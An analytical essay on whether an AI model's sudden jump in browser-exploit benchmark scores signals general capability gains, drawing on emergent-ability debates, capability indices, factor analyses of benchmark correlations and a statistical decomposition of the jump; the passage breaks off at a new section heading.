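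When a task requires many steps to all succeed, a small improvement in reliability at each step can greatly raise the overall success rate, whatever caused the improvement. Three extra percentage points per step could come from better general reasoning or from practice at writing exploits, and the effect on full exploits would be the same. A 66-fold rise is therefore weak evidence for either a huge gain in general capability or intensive security training.

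### An older dispute about sudden abilities

In the early 2020s, researchers noticed that large language models could do some tasks at which smaller ones failed completely. They called these skills "emergent abilities" and found them hard to predict from the results of smaller models. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that all-or-nothing scoring produced many of the apparent jumps.

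Schaeffer and colleagues' argument uses the same formula. If an answer contains *L* tokens and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, its probability of getting the whole answer right is about *p*ᴸ. The expected number of wrong tokens is about *L*(1 − *p*), which changes much more smoothly. They tested this on arithmetic problems with the GPT-3 family of models. Scores for the same answers jumped suddenly when only an exact match counted, but improved steadily when near misses earned credit. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, two all-or-nothing scores accounted for over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities. The formula treats tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged is not really true, but it reproduced the general shape of the results.

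Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often want exact answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 has little use for 37, even though it is close. Wei also pointed to tasks on which performance jumped even with partial credit. Barak's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the problem to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The athlete jumps gradually higher, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Barak adds that people may not know how to divide a real task into simpler parts until someone has solved it, so gradual progress on the parts doesn't necessarily make the jump in performance on the whole task predictable.

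Later experiments found some jumps that scoring alone can't explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that models assigned to the correct answer in multiple-choice exams. Even though this measure is continuous, it began to improve only after the models' prediction error in pretraining fell below a certain level. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained on addition from different random starting points fell into separate clusters, again on a continuous measure.

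*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces abrupt gains on tasks, such as copying text, to attention patterns, which control what earlier parts of a text the model uses. Transplanting these patterns into an earlier checkpoint made the ability appear sooner. These tasks are far simpler than attacking a browser, but the results show that a component skill can appear suddenly. A skill needed for the sandbox escape could have appeared the same way.

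### Why the leap can still matter

All-or-nothing scores can exaggerate how much a model has changed without exaggerating how much more dangerous it has become. Cheng and colleagues point out that triggering a bug shows only that someone can reach it, not that an attacker could use it to cause harm. An attacker stuck inside V8's sandbox has gained fairly little, while a complete exploit gives something like control of a whole browser tab. The rise from 2 full exploits to 132 is what matters most to a potential victim, so end-to-end scores are the better guide to danger.

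Reliability matters too, because a real attacker may get only one attempt. For one bug, Mythos Preview built an exploit that worked almost every time, while public exploits worked only some of the time. But even a full exploit on ExploitBench falls short of a real attack, because the benchmark gives the model the patch and a known version of V8, and it doesn't test whether an attack would evade security software. Partial progress can also be dangerous if an expert can complete the attack, so end-to-end scores are most informative about what a novice could do.

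Partial-credit scores are better for inferring general gains because they are less sensitive to the length of the chain, though on a security test they still measure only security. They also depend on what earns credit. Two of ExploitBench's 16 achievements are for running the faulty code, which is easy because the patch shows where it is. Without those two, Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8 would be about 2.5 to 1 instead of 1.9 to 1.

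### Other domains with long chains

If the broad reading is right, end-to-end scores should also jump on long tasks in other fields, such as large software projects, mathematical proofs, AI research experiments and office work that involves several applications. Scores on tests of short questions should improve much less. The jumps needn't coincide exactly, because models may start out more reliable in some fields than in others. The jumps should be smaller where mistakes are easy to detect and undo.

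Results suggest that software and office work do have long chains. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that the tasks models could complete 50 percent of the time were four to six times as long as those they could complete 80 percent of the time. The simple formula predicts a ratio of about three, so differences in task difficulty probably matter too.

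*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer. On a set of everyday tasks, three commercial agents earned 84 to 92 percent of the available partial credit, but the share of tasks they completed in at least one of three attempts varied more, from 67 to 85 percent. Some weaker agents completed nothing in whole categories but still made partial progress. If one of them improved enough to start finishing those tasks, its completion rate would make the ability seem to have appeared suddenly.

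The lack of a jump in other domains therefore isn't enough to refute the broad reading. A new model that still can't complete a long legal assignment may have improved at every step without yet being reliable enough to finish. Its failure would count against the broad reading only if its partial-credit score had also barely risen.

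## Do abilities in different domains rise together?

Because long tasks can hide a gain in one field and magnify it in another, comparing two or three domains is an unreliable test of the broad reading. Another approach is to measure how closely scores in different domains move together across many models and benchmarks. They move together closely enough that researchers can summarize a model with a single number. But much of this correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones and small models with large ones, so it is much weaker evidence that a model unusually good at one thing for its time will be unusually good at others.

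### How a capability index works

The method behind the ECI comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It deals with a practical problem, which is that old and new models rarely take the same tests. A new model would get nearly everything right on an old benchmark, and an old model would get almost nothing right on a new one. Ho and colleagues therefore give every model an ability and every benchmark a difficulty, both on the same scale, and assume that

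expected score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

Here σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. It is steep when the tasks in a benchmark are about equally hard and shallow when they range from easy to very hard.

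On the paper's scale, GPT-4o has an ability of 1.77 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of 22 percent for GPT-4o and 79 percent for GPT-5. If the difficulty were 4 instead, both models would score below 2 percent, and the benchmark would barely distinguish them.

Nobody can observe abilities, difficulties or slopes directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated them from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. They chose the values that brought predicted scores closest to the real ones. Models that took several benchmarks make it possible to put all the scores on one scale. If those models did worse on benchmark A than on benchmark B, then A is harder, and the ability estimate for a model that took only A accounts for that. The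 zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index now combines 41 benchmarks, and a model needs scores on at least four of them.

The formula resembles those of item response theory, which psychologists and educational testers use to estimate a person's ability from answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues apply it to average scores on whole benchmarks because results for individual questions are often unavailable. They point out that this makes the index depend on how test makers group questions into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the index.

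Ho and colleagues think their collection of benchmarks probably leans toward math and reasoning, and the general ECI contains almost no security benchmarks. This helps when judging a jump in security, because a gain confined to security would hardly move the general ECI. A rise in both security scores and the general ECI would therefore suggest that something besides security had improved.

With only one number per model, the formula reproduces scores fairly well. It accounts for 71 percent of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 percent on those with more than 40. The formula was fitted to these same scores, so this is an easier test than predicting new ones.

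### How closely scores agree

A simpler check is whether different benchmarks put models in the same order. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks rank models identically, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Across 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as math and coding. A benchmark therefore predicts rankings in another category almost as well as in its own. Some pairs had as few as five models in common, so the individual correlations are rough.

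In principal component analysis, the first component is the weighted sum of all the benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, this component captured about half the variance in scores on benchmarks created since 2023. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so a model that ranks high on it tends to do well on science questions, programming and advanced math. Epoch AI filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, which may have made the data look more uniform than they are.

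Factor analysis, a related method, assumes that a few unobserved quantities, called factors, produce the variation that benchmarks share. A benchmark's loading on a factor measures how closely its scores follow that factor. Researchers call a factor general when every benchmark has a high loading on it and it accounts for most of the shared variation.

Several teams have found a general factor in language models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75 percent of the variance, with every benchmark loading above 0.76 on it. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70 percent, though two more were larger than chance would produce.

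Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first component explained 90 percent of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. In tests of human intelligence, the figure is typically 40 to 60 percent. Krakauer notes that developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, so early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything. Human test-takers aren't successive versions like this, so the higher figure for models doesn't mean that their intelligence is more unified than people's.

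### What a single number misses

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis was much smaller and only borderline distinguishable from noise. It gave high weights to benchmarks where a model acts as an agent, such as by operating a computer, and negative weights to vision tests and the hardest tier of an advanced math benchmark. The five highest-ranked models were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness." The pattern fits Anthropic's reputation for concentrating on coding agents.

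Some of that pattern has lasted. Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for software engineering and math. As *Domain-specific ECI* explains, Epoch AI keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's ability from the benchmarks in one domain. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a math ECI of 160 does as well at math as one would expect of a model with a general ECI of 160. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude have done better at software engineering and worse at math than their general ECI would suggest, though the math scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were within one point of their general scores.

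Epoch AI scales these domain indices and the Cyber-ECI to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can't show whether models as a whole are improving faster at security than at math. They can still show a single model jumping ahead in one domain, which is how Epoch AI used the Cyber-ECI for Mythos Preview.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tests more formally whether one number is enough to describe a model's capability. It uses a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard, with 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate professional work or tasks for agents. The same model at different reasoning settings counts as separate configurations. The main results use only the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. The first factor accounted for 74.5 percent of the variance that the benchmarks share. Under a rule Zhu set in advance, the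 four benchmarks of professional work and agent tasks did not form a separate factor.

Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. For the work benchmarks, a simple average of the other scores explained 77 percent of the variation. Using three factors instead raised this to 81 percent, an improvement too consistent to be easily explained by chance. Three factors also did better on most of the other eight benchmarks. They beat the average with linear prediction methods, which fit the data best, but did worse than the average with methods based on decision trees.

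The two results are compatible because, with only 96 configurations, a second factor has to be large to pass the rule for counting factors, while a small improvement in prediction is easier to detect. So one number gives a good first guess about a model's score in an untested domain, but it misses some real structure. The hidden benchmark was also closely related to some of the other eleven. Predicting work scores without any work benchmarks would be harder, and closer to the problem of inferring legal or biological ability from a security test.

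Estimating several abilities separately is difficult because the data are sparse. A four-axis Bayesian extension of the ECI separates fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and performance on older question-answering tests. Only 6 percent of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs produced different sets of axes until the modelers assumed that human experts are at least as good as less skilled people on every axis, and that each new release in a family of models tends to improve on the last. The second assumption builds in some of the joint improvement in question, so the index is weak evidence that abilities rise together.

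### Release dates and model size

Almost any test will rank models released years apart in the same order. Epoch AI cites the example of METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete, which run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, two models that nearly any benchmark would rank the same way. Benchmarks that cover only recent models can differ more in how they rank them.

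In Zhu's analysis, release date alone accounted for about half the variation in models' scores on the first factor. When Zhu removed the part of each benchmark score that a straight-line trend in release date could predict and repeated the analysis, the first factor's share of the common variance fell by 14.9 percentage points, to 59.6 percent. The size of this fall is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from −5.3 to 32.7 points. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the fall was 24.1 points.

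Model size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined 4,395 models on 19 sets of reasoning and language tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns adjusted for the number of parameters in each model. In a conventional factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the common variance. Because this factor rose with model size, Kearns regarded it as a proxy for scale rather than a capability.

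Kearns proposed a different statistical model, in which size influences several abilities and each ability has an S-shaped relationship with scores. The three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the common variance, so none dominated. When Kearns kept the S-shaped relationship but left out size, the shares were almost the same, at 41, 37 and 14 percent. The S-shaped relationship therefore seems to have removed the dominant factor, and accounting for size added little. Whether an analyst finds a large general factor can depend partly on the curve they choose.

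Whether size counts as a capability matters less for interpreting a jump in one domain. If a developer trains a larger model and it gets better at everything, the broad reading is right, whatever we call the cause. However, comparing tiny models with huge ones can't show how abilities vary among models of about the same size.

### One ability or many investments?

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and developers must improve each one separately. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all of them.

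Scores in different domains can rise together whether or not they depend on a shared ability. Suppose a company releases three models a year apart, and they score 30, 50 and 70 percent on both a math benchmark and a law benchmark. One ability may have grown and raised both scores, or the company may have bought better math problems and hired more lawyers each year. The scores are perfectly correlated either way, and further models would not help distinguish the explanations if the company kept investing in both subjects.

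AI's history offers examples of each. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models, by contrast, learned to predict text from the web and overtook specialized systems at many language tasks. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) gives a reason to expect something like the deep world. All of today's language models start from the same training objective, predicting Internet text, and the paper hypothesizes that this objective dominates performance across benchmarks despite later training. This hypothesis is less convincing for a model that has since had a lot of reinforcement learning on selected tasks.

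A middle position is that tests can correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of smaller abilities. Krakauer cites this old objection to general intelligence, which comes from the psychologist Thomson. If each benchmark used a random 70 percent of a large pool of independent, equally important skills, any two benchmarks would have a correlation of about 0.7, close to the figure Epoch AI found, even though no single general ability was involved. An improvement would then spread to tasks that use the same skills, as from programming to security, but not necessarily to others.

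Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators don't need to assume that a trait underlies the scores. They define generality as a model's expected performance across a range of tasks, which testers can measure directly. This definition suits the broad reading, which requires only that many abilities improved. But someone who has results from only one domain still needs a reason to think that abilities are connected before inferring the untested ones.

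The most useful evidence would come from cases where developers invested unevenly. If a company concentrates on one domain, its models should improve in other domains too if the deep explanation is right, and lag in them if the contingent explanation is right. Epoch AI considers Claude's profile slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced math. The math gap later narrowed, but that fits either explanation, because Anthropic may have started to invest more in math or its work on coding may eventually have helped.

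Developers are also paying for training tasks and data from particular industries, which would make little sense if general improvement alone raised abilities enough in every domain. But training on those tasks might also improve a model's performance elsewhere, and developers might be counting on that.

Epoch AI also suggests testing models on unusual tasks that no developer has trained for. If the scores still followed the general factor, that would support the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. Benchmarks also tend to attract attention when the best models do badly on them, so well-known unusual tests may exaggerate the gaps. A more direct approach is to train a model in one domain and measure its progress in others.

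### Ahead of trend in one domain, or in all of them?

Even a very strong correlation between two domains may be little help in interpreting a jump in one of them, because a jump is a departure from the trend. The correlations above mostly compare overall levels, which include the trend.

Suppose a model's score in each of two domains is the sum of a trend that rises with release date and a departure specific to that model. If the trend and the spread of departures are the same in both domains, the correlation between the scores is

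(*T* + *ρD*) / (*T* + *D*)

where *T* is the variance due to the trend, *D* is the variance of the departures, and *ρ* is the correlation between departures in the two domains. Someone who wants to know whether a model with a jump in security is also ahead elsewhere needs *ρ*. When the models span several years, *T* is so large that *ρ* hardly affects the result.

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. We can assume that releases are evenly spaced and, purely for illustration, that departures have a standard deviation of 4 points.

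| Period covered by the models | Correlation between scores if departures are unrelated (*ρ* = 0) | Correlation between scores if departures are closely related (*ρ* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 1 year | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| 6 months | 0.20 | 0.84 |

Over three years, scores in the two domains would have a correlation of 0.90 even if being ahead of trend in one were unrelated to being ahead in the other. Over six months, the correlation would be very different depending on whether the two were related, but few leading models come out in that time, and a correlation based on a handful of models is unreliable.

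Krakauer comes closest to measuring *ρ*. For each of five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school math, competition math, programming and graduate-level science, Krakauer fitted a straight line to scores by release date and compared how far each model was above or below the lines. All ten correlations between these departures were positive, averaging 0.71, so models that were ahead of the trend on one benchmark were usually ahead on the others. Removing the trend reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90 percent to 77 percent.

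This gives some support to the broad reading, but the 19 models varied widely in general ability. Llama 2 70B Chat, from July 2023, had the lowest general score, while GPT-4, released four months earlier, was more than halfway up the scale. GPT-4 was far ahead of Llama 2 on every benchmark. Gaps like that produce a high correlation, but they don't show whether a model that beats other leading models in one domain also beats them in the rest. None of the five benchmarks measured security.

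Even in these data, a model's lead carried over to some subjects much more than to others. Departures in school math had a correlation of 0.90 with departures in programming, but 0.47 with departures in graduate-level science.

Krakauer also looked at models from shorter periods, using four of the benchmarks. The first component explained 92 percent of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 percent among seven models from the following months, and 64 percent among four models from September 2024 onward. Krakauer interprets this decline as growing specialization, but acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish it. Saturation could also cause the decline, because once every model scores near the maximum, more of the remaining variation is noise.

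Another of Krakauer's results is only weak evidence of specialization. After removing the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the average correlation was −0.24. But the five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in that component, so removing it forces each model's five remaining scores to add up to almost zero. If those remaining scores vary by similar amounts, their average correlation has to be about −0.25, whether or not models trade one skill for another. The remaining correlations of 0.59 between competition math and graduate-level science and 0.53 between school math and programming are more informative, because they suggest that each pair shares something beyond general ability.

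A better test would compare leading models released within a few months of each other, using several benchmarks in each domain. Zhu also recommends comparing models from the same release window, because this holds the trend fixed. The Claude results are a partial version of this test, since Epoch AI measures each model against its own general score. They show that a lead in software engineering can persist for several generations without a matching lead in math. Mythos Preview's lead of about seven months in exploit development could also come without matching leads in other domains, even with a correlation of 0.7 between benchmark scores.

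## How far should one jump move the overall estimate?

A model that is seven months ahead of the trend in one domain is probably ahead in others too, but its expected lead there is usually much less than seven months. How much less depends mainly on how far models stray from the trend for reasons specific to one domain.

### Splitting a jump into parts

Let *d* be a model's departure from the trend in one domain, measured in months. It has three parts:

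*d* = *λg* + *s* + *e*

Here *g* is the general gain, how far the model is ahead of the trend in general capability, and *λ* is how many months the domain's score moves for each month of general gain. The other two parts are *s*, the domain-specific skill, and *e*, the error, which includes differences in tools, budget and scoring. The three parts correspond to the broad, narrow and measurement readings.

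We observe *d* and want to estimate *g*. Suppose that, across many models, *g*, *s* and *e* vary independently, follow normal distributions and average zero. The zero average makes sense because the trend already describes the typical model. Then the best estimate of *g* is a fixed fraction of the jump, *kd*.

To find *k*, consider the estimate's mistakes, *g* − *kd*. If the mistakes tended to be positive whenever *d* was high, a larger *k* would do better, and if they tended to be negative, a smaller one would. With the best *k*, the mistakes are therefore uncorrelated with *d*, which means that

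*k* = Cov(*g*, *d*) / Var(*d*)

The variance, Var, is the square of the standard deviation, and the covariance, Cov, measures how two quantities vary together. Since *s* and *e* are unrelated to *g*, the covariance is just *λ*Var(*g*). The variances of independent parts add up, so Var(*d*) is *λ*²Var(*g*) + Var(*s*) + Var(*e*). This gives

expected general gain = *d* × *λ*Var(*g*) / (*λ*²Var(*g*) + Var(*s*) + Var(*e*))

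This example uses a jump of 7 months, the size of Mythos Preview's lead in exploit development. It assumes, purely for illustration, that *λ* is 1 and that the standard deviations are 2 months for general gains, 3 for domain-specific skill and 1 for error. The expected general gain is then 7 × 4 / (4 + 9 + 1), or 2.0 months. Domain-specific skill accounts for another 4.5 months and error for the remaining 0.5.

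The answer changes a great deal with the inputs.

| Inputs | Expected general gain from a 7-month jump |
|---|---|
| Starting values | 2.0 months |
| Domain-specific standard deviation of 1 month instead of 3 | 4.7 months |
| Error standard deviation of 3 months instead of 1 | 1.3 months |
| General standard deviation of 1 month instead of 2 | 0.6 months |
| *λ* of 2 instead of 1 | 2.2 months |

The larger error may be more realistic for Mythos Preview, because Epoch AI's 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months would correspond to a standard deviation of about 3 months if the error were normal. Even with the starting values, the 90 percent interval around the central estimate of a 2.0-month general gain runs from about −0.8 to 4.8 months, so one jump can't rule out that the model is slightly behind the trend in general capability.

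The last row of the table is relevant to exploit development, where a small improvement at every step can greatly raise the share of attacks that succeed. Doubling *λ* makes the domain a clearer signal of general capability, but it also means that a smaller general gain is enough to produce the same jump. These two effects nearly cancel, so the expected general gain barely changes. With *λ* at 2, the broad reading would correctly explain most of the jump (4.3 of the 7 months), but the general gain would be only 2.2 months.

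### What a second domain adds

Results from a second domain can move the estimate in either direction. If *λ* is 1 and the variances are the same in all *n* domains, the formula becomes

expected general gain = (sum of the departures) × Var(*g*) / (*n*Var(*g*) + Var(*s*) + Var(*e*))

Suppose the model is 7 months ahead in security and 5 months ahead in an unrelated domain, such as legal work. With the starting values, the expected general gain rises from 2.0 to 2.7 months. If the model is instead exactly on trend in legal work, the estimate falls from 2.0 to 1.6 months. A 2-month lead in legal work would leave the estimate unchanged, because that is the lead we would expect from the security result alone.

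A result of zero in the second domain is also evidence about the inputs. A 7-month gap between two domains would be very unlikely, at 3.5 standard deviations, if domain-specific skill had a standard deviation of only 1 month, but fairly ordinary if it had one of 3 months. Someone who assumed the smaller figure, and so expected a general gain of 4.7 months, should revise that assumption as well as the estimate.

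The second domain has to be unrelated because training for one domain can also improve performance in a neighboring one. Software engineering and security share many skills, so their domain-specific parts probably rise together. If these parts had a correlation of 0.7, a 5-month lead in software engineering would leave the estimate at 2.0 months, the same as with the security result alone. A lead in legal work, which is less related to security, would be better evidence.

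### The domain that makes the news

People usually start asking about a model's general capability because one of its results stood out. Developers test many domains, and the one that gets attention tends to have the highest result. On average, that result therefore falls further from the trend than the result in a domain chosen in advance.

With the starting values, a model with no general gain that is tested in five unrelated domains would still average about 3.7 months above the trend in its best domain. Departures from the trend in each domain have a standard deviation of √(9 + 1), or about 3.2 months, and the highest of five independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean.

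A 7-month jump would still be unusual. The chance of one that large is about 1.3 percent in a domain chosen beforehand and about 6.5 percent in at least one of the five. But many models come out each year. If ten models with no general gain were each tested in five domains, the highest of the 50 results would be about 7.1 months above the trend on average. Most of that lead would be real skill, because domain-specific skill varies much more than error in this example, but it wouldn't be evidence of a general gain.

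The estimate should use the results from every domain. If the model were 7 months ahead in security and on trend in four other domains, the expected general gain would be 0.9 months, compared with 2.0 months based on security alone. A reader who knew only the security result, and that it was the highest of the five, should still lower the estimate to about 1.6 months, because the other four must have been below 7. If a developer reports only its most impressive domain, readers can't make the full correction.

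### Some domains are better evidence than others

So far, every domain has had the same *λ* and variances. In practice, a jump in one domain may reveal more about general capability than an equal jump in another. Epoch AI found that individual benchmarks' correlations with the ECI ranged widely, from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. These figures are somewhat inflated because each benchmark is an input to the index.

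*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026), a study by researchers at LASR Labs, AISI and other institutions, compares domains more directly. The researchers wanted to know whether a saturated benchmark could still be useful if testers looked at how models solved the tasks. They used transcripts, which record a model's reasoning, messages and tool use, from four domains: coding, security, math and science.

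The experiment simulated saturation using past releases. For each six-month period, the researchers took eight new models and used seven or eight from the previous period as references. They treated a task as saturated if the three strongest reference models had all solved it. A language model judge then read pairs of correct solutions to these easy tasks and guessed which came from the more capable model. The researchers used comparisons among the reference models to convert the judge's preferences into ability estimates, and checked the estimates for the new models against their results on harder tasks.

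Across 16 new models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error was 0.26. Assigning every new model the average ability of the reference models gave an error of 1.37, about five times as high.

The researchers then used transcripts from one domain to predict ability in another. The results for coding and security were as follows.

| Transcripts used | Squared error in predicting coding ability | Squared error in predicting security ability |
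|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Security | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Math | 2.52 | 1.16 |
| Science | 1.59 | 0.94 |
| None (average of reference models) | 2.14 | 1.39 |

Coding and security transcripts predicted each other's domain well. When predicting coding ability, math transcripts had 18 times the error of coding transcripts, and science transcripts had 11 times. When predicting security ability, math transcripts had 4.4 times the error of security transcripts, and science transcripts had 3.6 times. Neither math nor science transcripts did significantly better than the reference average at predicting either ability.

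In the other direction, transfer was good. Coding and security transcripts predicted math and science ability with errors between 0.08 and 0.31. Math transcripts predicted math ability with an error of 0.42, and science transcripts predicted science ability with an error of 0.21. The differences weren't statistically significant, so coding and security transcripts did about as well as transcripts from the domain being predicted.

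Transfer from math is poor partly because models with similar math ability can differ widely in coding. On the study's scale, a Qwen3 reasoning model from July 2025 scored 1.05 in math and −0.80 in coding, while MiniMax-M2 scored 0.78 and 1.12. Their coding gap spans nearly the whole range among the late-2025 models.

However, a correlation between two abilities is the same both ways, so it can't by itself explain why transfer worked in only one direction. Coding and security tasks require a model to plan, use tools and respond to what happens, and their transcripts may reveal more about the model than a math solution does. The judge's estimates from math transcripts weren't reliably better than the reference average even for math. The relationship between math and coding may also have changed from one half-year to the next. The researchers couldn't tell whether the advantage of coding and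 security came from their subject matter or from tool use.

The study therefore gives only limited support for treating a jump in security as better evidence of general capability than a jump in math. It compares levels of ability among models that the researchers chose to span a wide range, whereas a jump is a departure from the trend. It also tests transcripts rather than scores. The security tasks were 117 hacking challenges from two older benchmarks, which are very different from building a browser exploit. The main experiments used models whose full reasoning is public, so they excluded Claude.

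In one physics example, the judge preferred the stronger model's answer for its explicit derivation but missed an error in it. When the first reasoning models with public transcripts arrived in early 2025, judges from the previous period badly underestimated their math ability. The average squared error was 6.20 for reasoning models and 0.24 for the others. So a relationship learned from past models can fail when developers change how they train new ones, which is also when a jump is most likely.

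### How much do domains vary?

The expected general gain can be 2.0 months or 4.7 months depending on the amount of domain-specific variation, so that variation is especially valuable to measure. Epoch AI's domain indices give a rough idea of its size. The best ECI score rises by about 14 points a year, so one point corresponds to a little under a month of progress.

Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives figures for two leading models in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 in general and 167 in software engineering, so it was about 2.6 months further ahead in software than in general. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in general, 170 in math and 164 in software. It was about 3.4 months further ahead in math than in general, and about 1.7 months less far ahead in software than in general. GPT-6 Astra therefore led Fable 5.1 by two points in general but trailed it by three in software.

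These gaps are consistent with a domain-specific standard deviation of 2 or 3 months, but three gaps are far too few to establish one. A domain index can be based on as few as two benchmarks, so some of each gap is probably noise. But the general index includes the math and software benchmarks, which hides some of the difference between the general and domain scores. None of the three gaps involves security.

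Part of the variation is also predictable. Claude models usually lead in software engineering, so a three-point advantage there for another Claude model would not be surprising. An analyst should subtract a model family's usual advantage before calculating *d*. These patterns can change, though, as Epoch AI found when Claude's gap in math narrowed.

Correlations between departures provide another way to estimate the inputs. When *λ* is 1 and every domain has the same variances, the fraction in the formula equals the correlation between a model's departures in two unrelated domains. The starting values give 4/14, or 0.29. Krakauer's average correlation of 0.71 would instead imply a general gain of about 5 months from a 7-month jump. Zhu's predictions also suggest a larger general gain than the starting values do. Release timing and scale alone explained 46 percent of the variation in scores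 on work-related benchmarks, while the average of a model's other scores explained 77 percent, so the other scores must contain a good deal of information that release dates don't.

But both of those analyses cover models of very different strength, which makes general capability look more important than it would be among leading models. The ECI's record-setting models vary much less. For the 13 that Epoch AI lists from September 2024 to June 2026, the standard deviation around a straight-line trend is about 1.2 points, or one month of progress. If that were the spread of general gains, the expected general gain from a 7-month jump would be 0.6 months. The 90 percent intervals for these models' scores are roughly 3 to 6 points wide, so measurement error could account for all of the scatter. However, the list leaves out every model that didn't set a record, so it understates how much leading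 models vary.

Plausible inputs therefore give anything from about half a month to 5 months. Results from several unrelated domains would narrow that range more than further study of the original jump.

### A jump in math or biology

The same steps apply to other domains. In math, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports what looks like a huge jump on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of expert-level problems. On the hardest tier, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent and Fable 5 scored 88 percent.

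The first step is to measure the jump against the trend across all companies, which makes it much smaller. GPT-5.5, launched about seven weeks before Fable 5, had already scored about 75 percent, so much of Claude's gain was catching up. Converting the remaining 13 points into months would require a trend for the benchmark, and the result would be imprecise because both scores are fairly close to the maximum.

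The next step is to choose the variances. Domain-specific skill may vary more in math than elsewhere, because answers to math problems are often easy to check automatically, which helps developers train models on them. If the standard deviation of that skill were 4 months and the other inputs kept their starting values, a 7-month jump in math would imply a general gain of 1.3 months. The last step is to look at the model's results in unrelated domains. GPT-6 Astra, for example, set a record in math but not in software engineering.

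In biology, Anthropic's result on predicting the assembly of a virus shell compares its models with specialized systems, not with a trend of earlier language models, so it gives no value for *d*. The models weren't explicitly trained for the task, which is a reason to expect a smaller domain-specific part. But Anthropic chose which result to announce, so the selection effect also applies. With only a few tests, the error would be large. If error and domain-specific skill both had standard deviations of 3 months, a 7-month jump would again imply a general gain of about 1.3 months.

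Nobody has good measurements of *λ* for any of these domains, or of the spread of general gains among leading models released at about the same time. It's also unclear how strongly domain-specific gains correlate across neighboring fields such as coding and security. The formula's assumption of normal distributions is doubtful too. If most developers train lightly on a domain and one occasionally invests heavily in it, very large jumps will usually be domain-specific, and the formula will overstate the general gain. It will understate the gain if general capability itself sometimes leaps, perhaps because a developer trains a much larger model.

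Even the unit of measurement is open to question. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that claims about the speed of progress need a scale on which equal distances mean equal gains in capability, but a benchmark may only rank models correctly. Epoch AI treats a 10-point rise in the ECI as equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but cautions that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. Measuring a jump in months avoids the problem when other models later reach the same score, because one can count the months until they do. No other model had reached Mythos Preview's score in exploit development when it appeared, so its seven-month lead depended on extending a straight line into the future. A differently curved scale would have given a different number.

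## Did Mythos Preview also improve outside security?

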